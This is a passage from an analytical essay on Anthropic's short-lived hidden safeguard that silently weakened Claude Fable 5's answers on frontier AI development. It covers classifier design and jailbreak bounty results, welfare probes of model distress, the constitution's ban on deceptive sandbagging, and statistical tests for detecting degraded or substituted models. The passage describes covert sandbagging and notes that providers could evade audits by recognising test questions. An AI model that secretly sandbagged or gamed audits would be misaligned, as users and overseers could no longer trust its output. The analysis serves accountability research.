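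A weakened answer could leave out a useful step or contain a mistake that wastes a week of the engineer's time. Willison wrote of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raised the possibility of a subtle bug inserted into the user's code. Anthropic had announced a limit on the model's effectiveness and did not mention planting errors. But a less capable model makes more mistakes on hard problems, so an engineer could have received faulty code even if no one at Anthropic intended it.

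### Three hundred requests in a million

Anthropic estimated that the guardrail affected about 0.03% of traffic, but did not define "traffic". If it meant requests, the figure is about one in 3,300. The number of people affected would be different if Anthropic was counting tokens, since a long programming session uses far more of them than a short question. The visible safeguards triggered in at most 5% of sessions, but the two figures can't be compared directly because a single session can contain hundreds of requests.

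The average also doesn't show how uneven the effect would have been, since Anthropic expected it to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For example, if a thousand organizations send a million requests between them, all 300 affected requests might come from one organization. If that organization sends the average number of requests, 1,000, the safeguard weakens 30% of its answers. If it sends 10,000, the share is 3%. An AI laboratory is more likely to be a heavy user, but even 3% is about one answer in 33, probably on the questions closest to its main work.

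Ready wrote that the safeguards affected 0.03% of developers, which confuses a share of traffic with a share of people. Neither of Anthropic's figures gives the number of individuals. An affected organization could be one person with an account or a company with thousands of engineers, most of whom never ask about training models.

The figures were also forecasts. Anthropic wrote "we estimate they will impact" before the public had used Fable 5, and did not explain how it reached the numbers. It may have run its detection methods on requests to earlier models, but people use a new model differently, particularly one that is better at research. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on X were confident the real rate was much higher. Users were not notified when the guardrail was applied, so these people could only judge from the quality of the answers. An error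 in the detection methods could have made the true figure higher or lower than the estimate.

Anthropic later said that hiding the safeguard had allowed narrower targeting, so keeping the figure low was part of the reason for hiding it. Because the estimate covers every request on which the safeguard acted, rightly or wrongly, it does not show how many of the 300 would have come from someone building a frontier model and how many from a student or safety researcher with a similar question.

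### Distress in the prototypes

Anthropic's most detailed account of testing the hidden version is in Section 7.6 of the card, the section on the model's welfare. Anthropic considers it possible that its models have experiences or interests that matter morally, and it looks for signs of distress before releasing them. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in running copies of Mythos 5.

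It compared these failures to "answer thrashing", which Anthropic had described in the card for Mythos Preview. The model sets out to write a certain word or number and writes a different one. It notices the mistake and tries again but makes the same mistake, sometimes many times, with growing expressions of anger or distress. It usually recovers but occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic estimated that this happened in about 0.01% of the transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and did not expect to see it much in ordinary use.

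The comparison suggests that the prototypes may have looped because the safeguard pushed the model's output one way while the rest of its processing pointed another. Steering or an adapter might cause this conflict, but so could a prompt with contradictory instructions. Loops would also have made it hard to keep the safeguard hidden, because a user who saw Fable 5 repeatedly correct itself would know that something was wrong.

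After these failures, Anthropic tracked outward signs of distress in the model's behavior and used probes to look for internal ones. A probe measures how strongly a model's activations point in a direction associated with a concept, in this case an emotion. Anthropic averaged the readings over 40 examples of answer thrashing in Mythos Preview. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong word and stayed high until the model recovered, while readings for "calm" and "content" fell and then returned to normal.

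Anthropic said that the version it launched on 9 June did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard. Mowshowitz did not believe this, and argues in his welfare review, *Fable and Mythos*, that such interference is obviously distressing to Claude, that the model had directly warned Anthropic, and that better measurements would have shown the distress. He assumes his conclusion, though, and Anthropic had noticed distress in the prototypes, which suggests it could at least recognize severe cases.

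Milder cases are harder to rule out. Anthropic published no figures in Section 7.6, so a reader can't tell how many conversations it examined or how small an increase it could have detected. Probes may also be less reliable here. Steering changes the activations a probe measures, and an adapter changes the weights that produce them. Either could shift the probe's reading without changing anything that matters for welfare, or cause a problem in a direction the probe does not cover. Anthropic did not explain how it dealt with this.

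Anthropic was cautious about the probes in general. It had evidence that these internal representations of emotion influence what the model does, but found that they also respond to surface features of the text. Mythos 5's ratings of how it felt about its situation were only moderately correlated with the most closely related probes, at 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The probe readings also became more positive when the interviewer claimed to be from Anthropic's model welfare team. Mowshowitz thought the obvious explanation was that training had taught the model to show positive emotions when it knew it was being tested. But he also found it plausible that the readings rose because Anthropic had used conversations with distressed users as its baseline, and an interview with the welfare team signals that no such user is present.

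Even perfect internal readings would not show whether the model feels distress, because a system could have internal states that work like distress without feeling anything. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments do not address whether the model has experiences. It put more trust in comparisons and in cases where independent measures agree. The finding about the launched version is a comparison that draws on both behavior and internal readings, so it is more informative than a single score, but it only supports a claim about apparent distress.

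During development, Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them, both by hand and with automated interviewers. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic wrote that it had resolved the central ones by the launch, without saying what they were. In separate automated interviews about its circumstances, the model accepted steering for safety and research but was concerned about wider uses. Weakening a customer's answers doesn't fit easily into either category, although Anthropic would have called it safety.

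After the change on 11 June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 preferred the visible version and that this version did not increase apparent distress. The model still had some concerns. Anthropic did not expect to resolve them fully, but said it was working to address them to a degree Mythos 5 found acceptable.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports a similar conversation outside Anthropic. Asked about the policy, Fable 5 described silent degradation as "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal" but called a narrow, publicly disclosed version of the practice defensible. The piece also notes that Fable 5 had searched the web during the conversation and had probably picked up some of its opinions from articles about the protest.

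These answers show how the model tends to respond when someone explains the two designs to it. They are weak evidence of an inner preference, since Anthropic trains Claude to value honesty and would expect it to favor an open refusal over a hidden limit. Mythos 5 similarly said in 82% of its responses in the automated interviews that its opinions about its own situation might be a product of training, and in 99% that it could not tell accurate self-perception from a convincing imitation.

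## Why a hidden safeguard could be narrower than a visible one

Anthropic's reason for hiding the frontier-development safeguard was mainly technical. In the explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, but that Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly. On this reasoning, the hidden version would interfere with fewer harmless requests.

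A visible block withholds the answer but also reveals that the request fell in the restricted area. Honest users need this information so they can go elsewhere or report a mistake, but hostile users get it too. Mowshowitz compared the notice to an "oracle" that anyone can consult about what triggers the classifier. After enough attempts, a hostile user knows roughly where the boundary lies and can look for useful help just outside it. The developer therefore has to widen the restricted area until anything outside it is of little use to an attacker, and most of the additional requests this blocks are harmless.

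The hidden version gave users no sign that it had acted, so a disappointing answer could be due to the safeguard, a hard question or a poor explanation by the user. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, this probably makes the safeguard harder to jailbreak (get around by clever prompting), because many automated attacks depend on feedback from each attempt. The essay cites work in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used such feedback to defeat an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers.

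### What a wider boundary costs

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how likely it is to belong to the restricted category. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags every request that scores above it. Three rates describe the result:

- recall is the share of true targets that the classifier flags;
- the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags;
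- precision is the share of flagged requests that are true targets.

Lowering the threshold catches more true targets and more harmless requests. How much precision suffers depends on how rare the targets are. If p is the share of true targets in all traffic, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, even a small f can swamp the top of the fraction. As an illustration, suppose that 300 of 1,000,000 requests are true targets, and compare a narrow setting with a broad one:

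| | Narrow setting | Broad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| True targets flagged | 270 | 297 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 73% | 2.9% |

The broad setting catches 27 more true targets and flags about 9,900 more harmless requests, or roughly 370 for each additional target. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 97 of every 100 flags are mistakes.

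The figure of 300 is similar to Anthropic's forecast for the hidden version, although the forecast also included mistaken flags. In the system card, Anthropic did not give the recall, false-positive rate or precision of either version.

The table's figures also hold only if users don't adapt. If the narrow setting were visible and hostile users learned to get half of the 270 flagged requests past it, recall would fall from 90% to 45%. Hiding the outcome helps to preserve the classifier's existing recall, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate, so the developer can keep the threshold high.

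A developer can also widen a filter by enlarging the category it covers, as Anthropic did in biology. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons-related questions was enough. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a handover to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

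### How narrow Anthropic's visible classifiers had become

Anthropic's research shows how large the drawbacks of a robust visible classifier can be, and how much they can be reduced. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a constitution, here meaning a list of rules about permitted and restricted content, not the document on Claude's character. For example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but not explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

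They trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the model if the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most requests in a domain. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They failed even though Anthropic had described the prototype's architecture to them and, for most of the program, told them which answers in their first submission had succeeded. A visible classifier can thus hold up when attackers get a fair amount of feedback, but this one refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

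For a second version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and changed how they set the thresholds. They limited false positives, including to an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of longer conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. In automated tests, the model blocked more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours testing the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

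A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a design that uses much less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates an answer together with the request that prompted it. They then split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Only the second can trigger a refusal, so the first can have a low threshold without disrupting users.

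In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a classifier built from a small Claude model. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Added computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
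|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with two classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in substantial detail. At the rate found for the two-stage system without the probe, the expected number would be between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

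Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the previous year's 0.38%. The older figure measured additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, under a different set of rules. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

Even so, 0.05% is 500 requests in a million, not far above the 300 that Anthropic expected the hidden version to affect. A visible classifier can therefore be narrow and fairly robust, at least for weapons. Anthropic had spent more than a year improving the weapons classifiers, and it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

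Frontier development may also be a harder category to define. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, an essay critical of the safeguard, points out that a pretraining pipeline is made of ordinary parts, and that the same code patterns appear whether someone is training a frontier system or a small model for their own product. A classifier can look for chemicals on a restricted list, but a few lines of training code may not show how large the project is.

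The weapons results also apply to a different kind of attacker. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who lack expertise, need reliable answers to nearly every step and can't check those answers. A rival laboratory has experts who can check them, and it benefits from help with even part of a project. A classifier that stops universal jailbreaks might still let through enough scattered help to speed up such a laboratory's work.

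### The cost of suspicion

Mowshowitz accepted that, judged by its outputs alone, the hidden version was the gentlest option compatible with Anthropic's aims. But he thought it was a serious mistake, because people who never triggered the safeguard would still worry about it. Whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, somebody would wonder whether Anthropic had sabotaged it. He argued that if users suspect interference in 3% of requests, or if 10% or 50% of organizations worry about it, the result is far worse than a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases.

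By his hypothetical figures, the hidden version would weaken 300 answers in a million requests and leave users suspicious of 30,000, while a visible version ten times as broad would downgrade 3,000. If a weakened answer does as much harm as a visible downgrade, the hidden version is worse for users once the average suspicion does more than 9% as much harm as a downgrade. If the visible version used the broad setting from the earlier example, which flags about 10,300 requests, that threshold would rise to about a third. The case for hiding a filter therefore gets stronger the more a developer would have to widen a visible one.

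There is some evidence that suspicion of the safeguard did harm. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations its author had with many friends in AI safety research on the day after the launch. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. A researcher who goes back to Opus 4.8 out of caution loses as much as one whom Anthropic visibly downgrades, and loses it on every request. The conversations took place within one circle at the height of the protest, so they don't show how many users felt this way or whether the worry would have faded.

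Mowshowitz's comparison also includes the harm to users but not how much help each version would keep from careless developers, which was the safeguard's purpose. If the hidden version had blocked much more of that help, Anthropic could have argued that some suspicion was justified, but the company has not published evidence that the hidden version blocked more.

Hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes harder to correct. A user who sees a mistaken block can report it or try another tool, as *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* notes, but a user who gets a silently weakened answer can do neither. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says user complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and argues that a silent safeguard would remove both that feedback and much of the incentive to improve. The author also worries that Anthropic could broaden such a safeguard without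 outsiders noticing.

Anthropic could still have looked for errors itself. With Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, partly to identify false positives. But a reviewer who sees only some training code may not know what it is for, and the user, who does know, would have had no reason to explain. Narrow targeting was the main benefit of hiding the safeguard, so losing corrections from users was a particular drawback.

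### Whether the secret could have lasted

Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the card, so both rivals and honest researchers who read it knew to be suspicious of answers about training infrastructure. Disclosure was more honest than silence, but it created the suspicion that Mowshowitz described and made the safeguard less effective against anyone who knew about it.

Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how much protection remained. One argued that a state-backed group would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because such a group would never have seen the model's full-strength work on AI research. A model's best answers may also be rare even without interference, so the group could learn little from a single poor answer. Explicit refusals would still reveal more, and a group that had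 to make many more attempts would give Anthropic more chances to notice it.

On that view, hiding the safeguard would have slowed capable opponents without stopping them. It would probably have worked better against people with less time and expertise, but they were not the people Anthropic was most worried about. The foreign chip developers a spokesperson had mentioned to Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, employ people who can judge technical work.

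Anthropic could have kept the safeguard secret longer by leaving it out of the card. Some commenters thought this would have been easy, since users already suspect AI companies of quietly weakening their models to save money. Others pointed out that a leak would then have done far more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and that some of its researchers would have objected.

The essay also asks why Anthropic did not hide its other safeguards if hiding makes them more robust, since a cyberattack or a biological weapon seems more urgent than a competitor's training run. Anthropic has not answered this directly. One possible reason is that hidden mistakes in those areas could be dangerous. A security team given a deliberately weak review of its software might conclude that the software was safe. If so, the same concern applies to AI safety researchers who use Fable 5 to test other models, though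 the consequences would usually be less immediate.

### Other ways to restrict access

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could remove people from Fable 5, ban their accounts or approve users in advance. A ban lets the company judge a customer by many requests. At the broad setting in the earlier example, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests would get about ten mistaken flags, while a laboratory with 300 true targets among its 1,000 requests would get about 300 flags. Anthropic could easily tell the two apart without revealing to either which requests raised suspicion.

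The classifier's real errors would be less evenly spread across users. A university group that trains small models might trigger it every day and so look much like an AI laboratory. Bans also come too late to prevent the first weeks of use, and a banned group can open a new account.

Anthropic could have kept a broad filter and exempted users it had approved in advance. Its planned biology program would start with a small number of researchers from various life science organizations. A similar program for AI research could have exempted academic safety groups, for example. But it would have favored established institutions, and independent researchers would have had to wait for approval or work under the filter.

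Forethought proposed that AI companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and that they publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, as well as the model. Independent verification could follow later. Anthropic did disclose the hidden version, so it would not clearly have broken a promise limited to undisclosed interventions. Forethought therefore added that companies should disclose such measures prominently. These rules would not make a classifier more precise, but a company bound by them would have to make its classifier precise without relying on secrecy.

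Anthropic could also have delayed the general release further, in line with its earlier caution over Mythos Preview. In a later post about biology, it estimated that waiting until Fable 5's safeguards were much better would have delayed users' access by weeks or months. It chose to launch with a very broad classifier and refine it afterward. Mowshowitz made a similar argument for the visible filters in general, saying that users who sometimes get Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 are still better off than users who have only Opus 4.8.

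Anthropic could have treated frontier development the same way from the start. After the protest, it quickly promised a visible replacement. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized the "robustness and coverage" of its classifiers to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. So it could launch quickly with a visible safeguard if it accepted more false positives.

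## Why researchers objected to a limit they could not see

Several critics thought a visible safeguard that blocked too much would still be better than a hidden one. The AI researcher Rohan Anil preferred open blocking, because a user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak may build on it. An engineer may spend a week carrying out a poor plan for a training run and then use the results as a baseline for later experiments, whereas after a refusal they would lose a few minutes and turn to another model.

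People have to check a language model's answers anyway, since Fable 5 also made mistakes without any interference. But checking catches obvious errors, such as code that crashes, more reliably than omissions. A training setup that runs at half the possible speed can pass every test, so the engineer has no reason to look for a faster one.

The weakened answers also cost the same as normal ones. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* compares this to a fuel station that charges for premium and pumps regular. How much customers overpaid depends on how much worse the answers were, which Anthropic did not disclose. But if customers had known about the limit, they could have considered Opus 4.8 at half the price.

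### Whose intentions the model should follow

Nathan Lambert made a more fundamental objection in Interconnects, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". AI safety researchers worry about models that appear to help while secretly holding back. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Fable 5 would have looked like one of these models to a user, although its training had not gone wrong and Anthropic was holding it back. The essay concludes that the central question may become whether an AI company is aligned with humanity, but adds that sandbagging competitors falls far short of showing that Anthropic is misaligned.

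Anthropic could answer part of Lambert's charge by saying that the model did what its developer intended. Alignment can't mean doing whatever the user wants, since few people would call a model misaligned for refusing to help with a biological weapon. But unlike a refusal, the hidden guardrail misled users. It could also have confused safety research. An outside researcher who found Fable 5 underperforming on machine learning tasks could not have told whether the model was sandbagging on its own or Anthropic had caused it.

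Lambert feared that a later model might silently manipulate a workplace that it considered an unsafe user of AI, though he noted that Anthropic had not done this. Forethought similarly says that a company could make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question or make an impartial one favor a government, and that it could do so only for one political party or one person. Governments could also press companies to use such methods. None of this is evidence about Anthropic's plans. But a system that detects a topic and quietly changes the answer can be adapted to other topics, and users would have to rely on the company not to do so.

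### The effect on science

Behnam Neyshabur mocked the safeguards in a post that Goldman quoted, imagining how Fable 5 would treat medical researchers. The model tells someone working on AI for cancer, "Sorry, I can't help you," and tells someone working on AI for Alzheimer's disease that it is "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part. The first reply resembles Anthropic's visible biology safeguard, and the second resembles the hidden guardrail on AI research.

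Anthropic defended the classifiers as narrowly targeted, writing in the revised system card that they "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". A group training a small model to read brain scans is doing work far from frontier language models. A group training a large model on protein sequences is closer, because it may need much the same infrastructure for spreading the work over many chips. But a visible safeguard can block that group too, perhaps more often than a hidden one, so Neyshabur's complaint is partly about the restriction itself.

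Secrecy also does harm when researchers are studying the model itself. According to Understanding AI, critics worried that academic researchers would not be able to benchmark Fable 5. Testers can work around visible fallbacks because they can count them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and included those answers in a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the Opus 4.8 answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

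With the safeguard hidden, anyone testing how well Fable 5 trains language models would have gotten a single score that mixed full-strength and weakened answers in unknown proportions. Outsiders also need this kind of test to check how much a model accelerates AI research, the concern that led Anthropic to add the safeguard.

### Disclosure on page 13

Goldman described the disclosure as "buried" in the 319-page card. It was on page 13, in the introduction, so anyone who started reading would have reached it fairly soon. The complaint applies better to the launch post, which left the safeguard out. Anthropic may have literally kept its promise in the post to announce every handover to Opus 4.8, since this safeguard did not hand requests to another model. But a customer who read only the post would reasonably have expected a notice with every new restriction.

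Some developers already had reason to be suspicious. Earlier in 2026, according to Goldman, Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and many developers complained that the changes made it perform worse.

Publishing the passage let critics find it within hours of the release and force a change, but a public document is a poor substitute for a notice in the conversation. Many people use Claude through another company's product and have no reason to read a system card. Even those who had read the card couldn't tell which answers to distrust.

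### A rule against pretending to try

Anthropic had already told Claude not to give this kind of answer. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should do its best on a task or make clear where it is falling short. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", or deliberately giving a worse answer "while implying that this is the best it can do". Claude doesn't have to share its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

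The constitution allows Claude to refuse to help with frontier development but forbids it to secretly give a worse answer. That rule covers Claude's own choices, whereas Anthropic imposed the hidden limit from outside, so whether the limit broke the rule depends partly on the method. If Anthropic added an instruction to hold back, Claude itself would have had to give a worse answer and conceal this, which would break the rule. If Anthropic used a steering vector or an adapter, Claude might have been doing its best without knowing that its abilities had been reduced. In that case, only Anthropic would have misled users.

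Askell and colleagues also write that the aim is for all of Anthropic's "other guidance and training to be consistent with" the constitution. An instruction in the prompt is guidance, and PEFT is training. Steering is arguably neither, but the commitment would mean little if Anthropic could avoid it by choosing a different technique.

Anthropic allows operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, to limit what Claude does but not to turn it against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". Anthropic therefore denied its own users information that it normally expects Claude to give to an operator's users.

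In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed the safeguard in a system card. Askell and colleagues promise in the preface to be open, in places such as system cards, about the ways Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions. But that promise follows a remark about how difficult training is, so it seems to be about unintended shortcomings, and Anthropic chose this safeguard. Forethought judged that the safeguard "plausibly" ran contrary to the constitution. The rule's wording justifies that caution, but the safeguard conflicted more clearly with the rule's purpose, because a user who received a weakened answer would have had the false impression the rule is meant to prevent.

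### Do all models have hidden limits?

Zvi Mowshowitz opposed the secrecy, but argued in his review of the system card that some critics wanted a standard no developer meets. He wrote that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, because its models would not otherwise stay so reliably asexual and nonviolent. Developers don't always understand what their training has inhibited. He also asked whether anyone would expect a human executive assistant to do whatever they wanted.

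Users never see all of a model's limits. If a model writes a dull fight scene, the reader can't tell whether training made it too cautious or it is just bad at writing them. Nobody could attach a notice to every such effect of training.

The safeguard differed from training in what the developer could know about a particular answer. Training affects the whole model, and usually nobody can say whether a given inhibition shaped a given reply. The frontier-development safeguard acted on requests that Anthropic's system had detected, so at that moment the company had information the user lacked and could have passed it on. By comparison, an executive assistant may refuse to work on a project, but most employers would object if the assistant only pretended to try.

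Another defense is that Anthropic disclosed the practice. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, offers a way to assess this. The term comes from car regulation. Volkswagen's software recognized when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced the engine's emissions, which were much higher on the road. Ferrara defines an AI defeat device by three conditions:

- something about the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use;
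- the system changes its behavior accordingly, and neither the model nor its operator declares what triggers the change;
- the system does better on the test's stated criterion than it does in ordinary use.

Ferrara says an honest safety filter, which declares what it detects and visibly refuses, is not a defeat device. The hidden version of the safeguard was not a defeat device by this definition either, because Anthropic had declared the trigger in general and a test of frontier-development skills would have set it off just as real work did. The disclosure answers the charge of a secret policy, but the safeguard was still not an honest filter in Ferrara's sense, because users couldn't see when Anthropic applied it to them.

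Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect only 0.03% of traffic, a figure defenders could also cite. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* objects that only Anthropic, which benefits from a low number, could measure it, because the safeguard left no trace that others could count. To check the number or the size of the effect, outsiders would have had to detect the limit from the answers alone.

### Comparing two sets of answers

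A single reply gives little evidence of a hidden limit. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper when a notice said the task had been handed to Opus 4.8. The work was so good that the commenter would not have known without the notice. To find a hidden limit, a user would have to collect many answers from both the suspect system and a reference system, then use what statisticians call a two-sample test to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

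Researchers have developed such tests for a related problem. Many companies sell access to the same openly published models, and some save money by running a cheaper version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers of commercial services with those of reference copies. They measured the distance between the two sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

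D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. The most effective k counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two 50-token answers from the same system match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different systems also match at 20, D is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 15, D is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To see whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often D is at least as large.

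With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Researchers could also detect that someone had fine-tuned a model on computer code from how it continued Wikipedia passages. A permanently active adapter in Fable 5 might have left similar traces in unrelated answers, but one that Anthropic attached only to flagged requests would not have.

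### How many tasks a test needs

An engineer cares more about whether answers work than about their wording. Gao and colleagues' method includes this case, because k can compare whether two answers succeed. Suppose that Fable 5 at full strength completes 80% of a set of training-infrastructure tasks and that the weakened version completes 70%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

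n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.75. The top of the fraction comes to about 2.93 and the bottom is 0.01, so the tester needs about 293 tasks per group, or 586 in total.

A company could afford this. If each task used 100,000 output tokens, the output for 293 tasks would cost about $1,465 at Fable 5's prices. But the number of tasks needed rises quickly as the effect shrinks. Telling an 80% success rate from a 75% one takes about 1,094 tasks per group. If the safeguard acted on only one task in ten, the tester's overall success rate would fall from 80% to 79%, and detecting that would take around 25,600 tasks per group. The tester would therefore have to choose tasks that trigger the safeguard, without a published definition of which tasks do.

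### No full-strength model to compare with

The harder problem is getting answers from the unrestricted model for comparison. Auditors of Llama services can download the original weights, but Anthropic does not publish Fable 5's, so an ordinary user had only the restricted model.

Better statistics don't remove this obstacle. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for services that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model on each answer and counts the answers that model would have been very unlikely to produce. With 200 requests, the test detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the comparison on short answers, two earlier tests calibrated the same way never detected it. But the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how unlikely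 an answer is. The test also adjusts for changes that shift all the answers together, such as a standing instruction, because honest services make them too. If Anthropic had added the same instruction to every flagged request, the test might not have detected it.

Other researchers use different reference points. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares unofficial resellers with the official service, but with Fable 5 the official service was under suspicion. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares a service with its own earlier state, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the safeguard in place. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this research mostly looks for one model replacing another, which leaves out cases where the provider considers the model unchanged. The hidden version of the safeguard was close to such a case,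 since Anthropic altered Fable 5's behavior and still served it as Fable 5.

The limits of text-only tests were already apparent in 2025. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to distinguish models from copies compressed to lower numerical precision. Classifiers that had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier research did no better than chance at this task. Tests work better with log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token, but Anthropic did not provide them as of March 2025.

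Cai and colleagues also warn, as does *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and answer them with the genuine model. This would have been less of a problem with Fable 5, because questions about training infrastructure were supposed to trigger the safeguard.

A determined tester had a few imperfect substitutes for a full-strength model:

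- **Opus 4.8.** If Fable 5 did worse than the older model on frontier-development tasks, something was probably wrong. If it did better, it could still have been well below its best.
- **Anthropic's published scores.** The company reported how much Mythos 5 could speed up a small training run, but the result depends on the hardware and the starting code.
- **Mythos 5.** A vetted partner could have compared the two models, provided that Anthropic had left the safeguard off in Mythos 5.
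- **Fable 5 with different wording.** Ferrara proposes changing one suspected trigger at a time and looking for a sudden change in behavior. A tester could describe the same coordination problem as part of a language model's training run in one version and a weather simulation in the other.

The last approach needs no second model. But if Fable 5 solved 80% of the weather versions and 70% of the training versions, it might know more about weather simulations. If the two rates were equal, the safeguard might have acted on both versions or on neither. A tester could reduce these doubts with several disguises, each requiring hundreds of tasks. The hidden version was in use for only a few days, which left little time for such a study.

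### Checking the promise of a notice

When Anthropic replaced the hidden version, it promised to notify users of every fallback. "You will see this every time it happens," it wrote in the post that Willison reproduced. Users can check part of this promise because Opus 4.8 is available separately. They can compare the answers labeled Opus 4.8 after a fallback with answers they request from it directly.

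The tester can also look for silent handovers by comparing Fable 5's unlabeled answers about frontier development with those of Opus 4.8. If the two sets were indistinguishable in a large sample, that would be good evidence that Fable 5 was handing over requests without a notice. Gao and colleagues' test almost always detected when two texts came from different models, but for some pairs within the Llama family it detected the difference only about 75% of the time. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are both Claude models, so telling them apart might take more answers. Passing such a test would not certify the service, because the result applies only to the answers in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* gives the same warning about similar checks.

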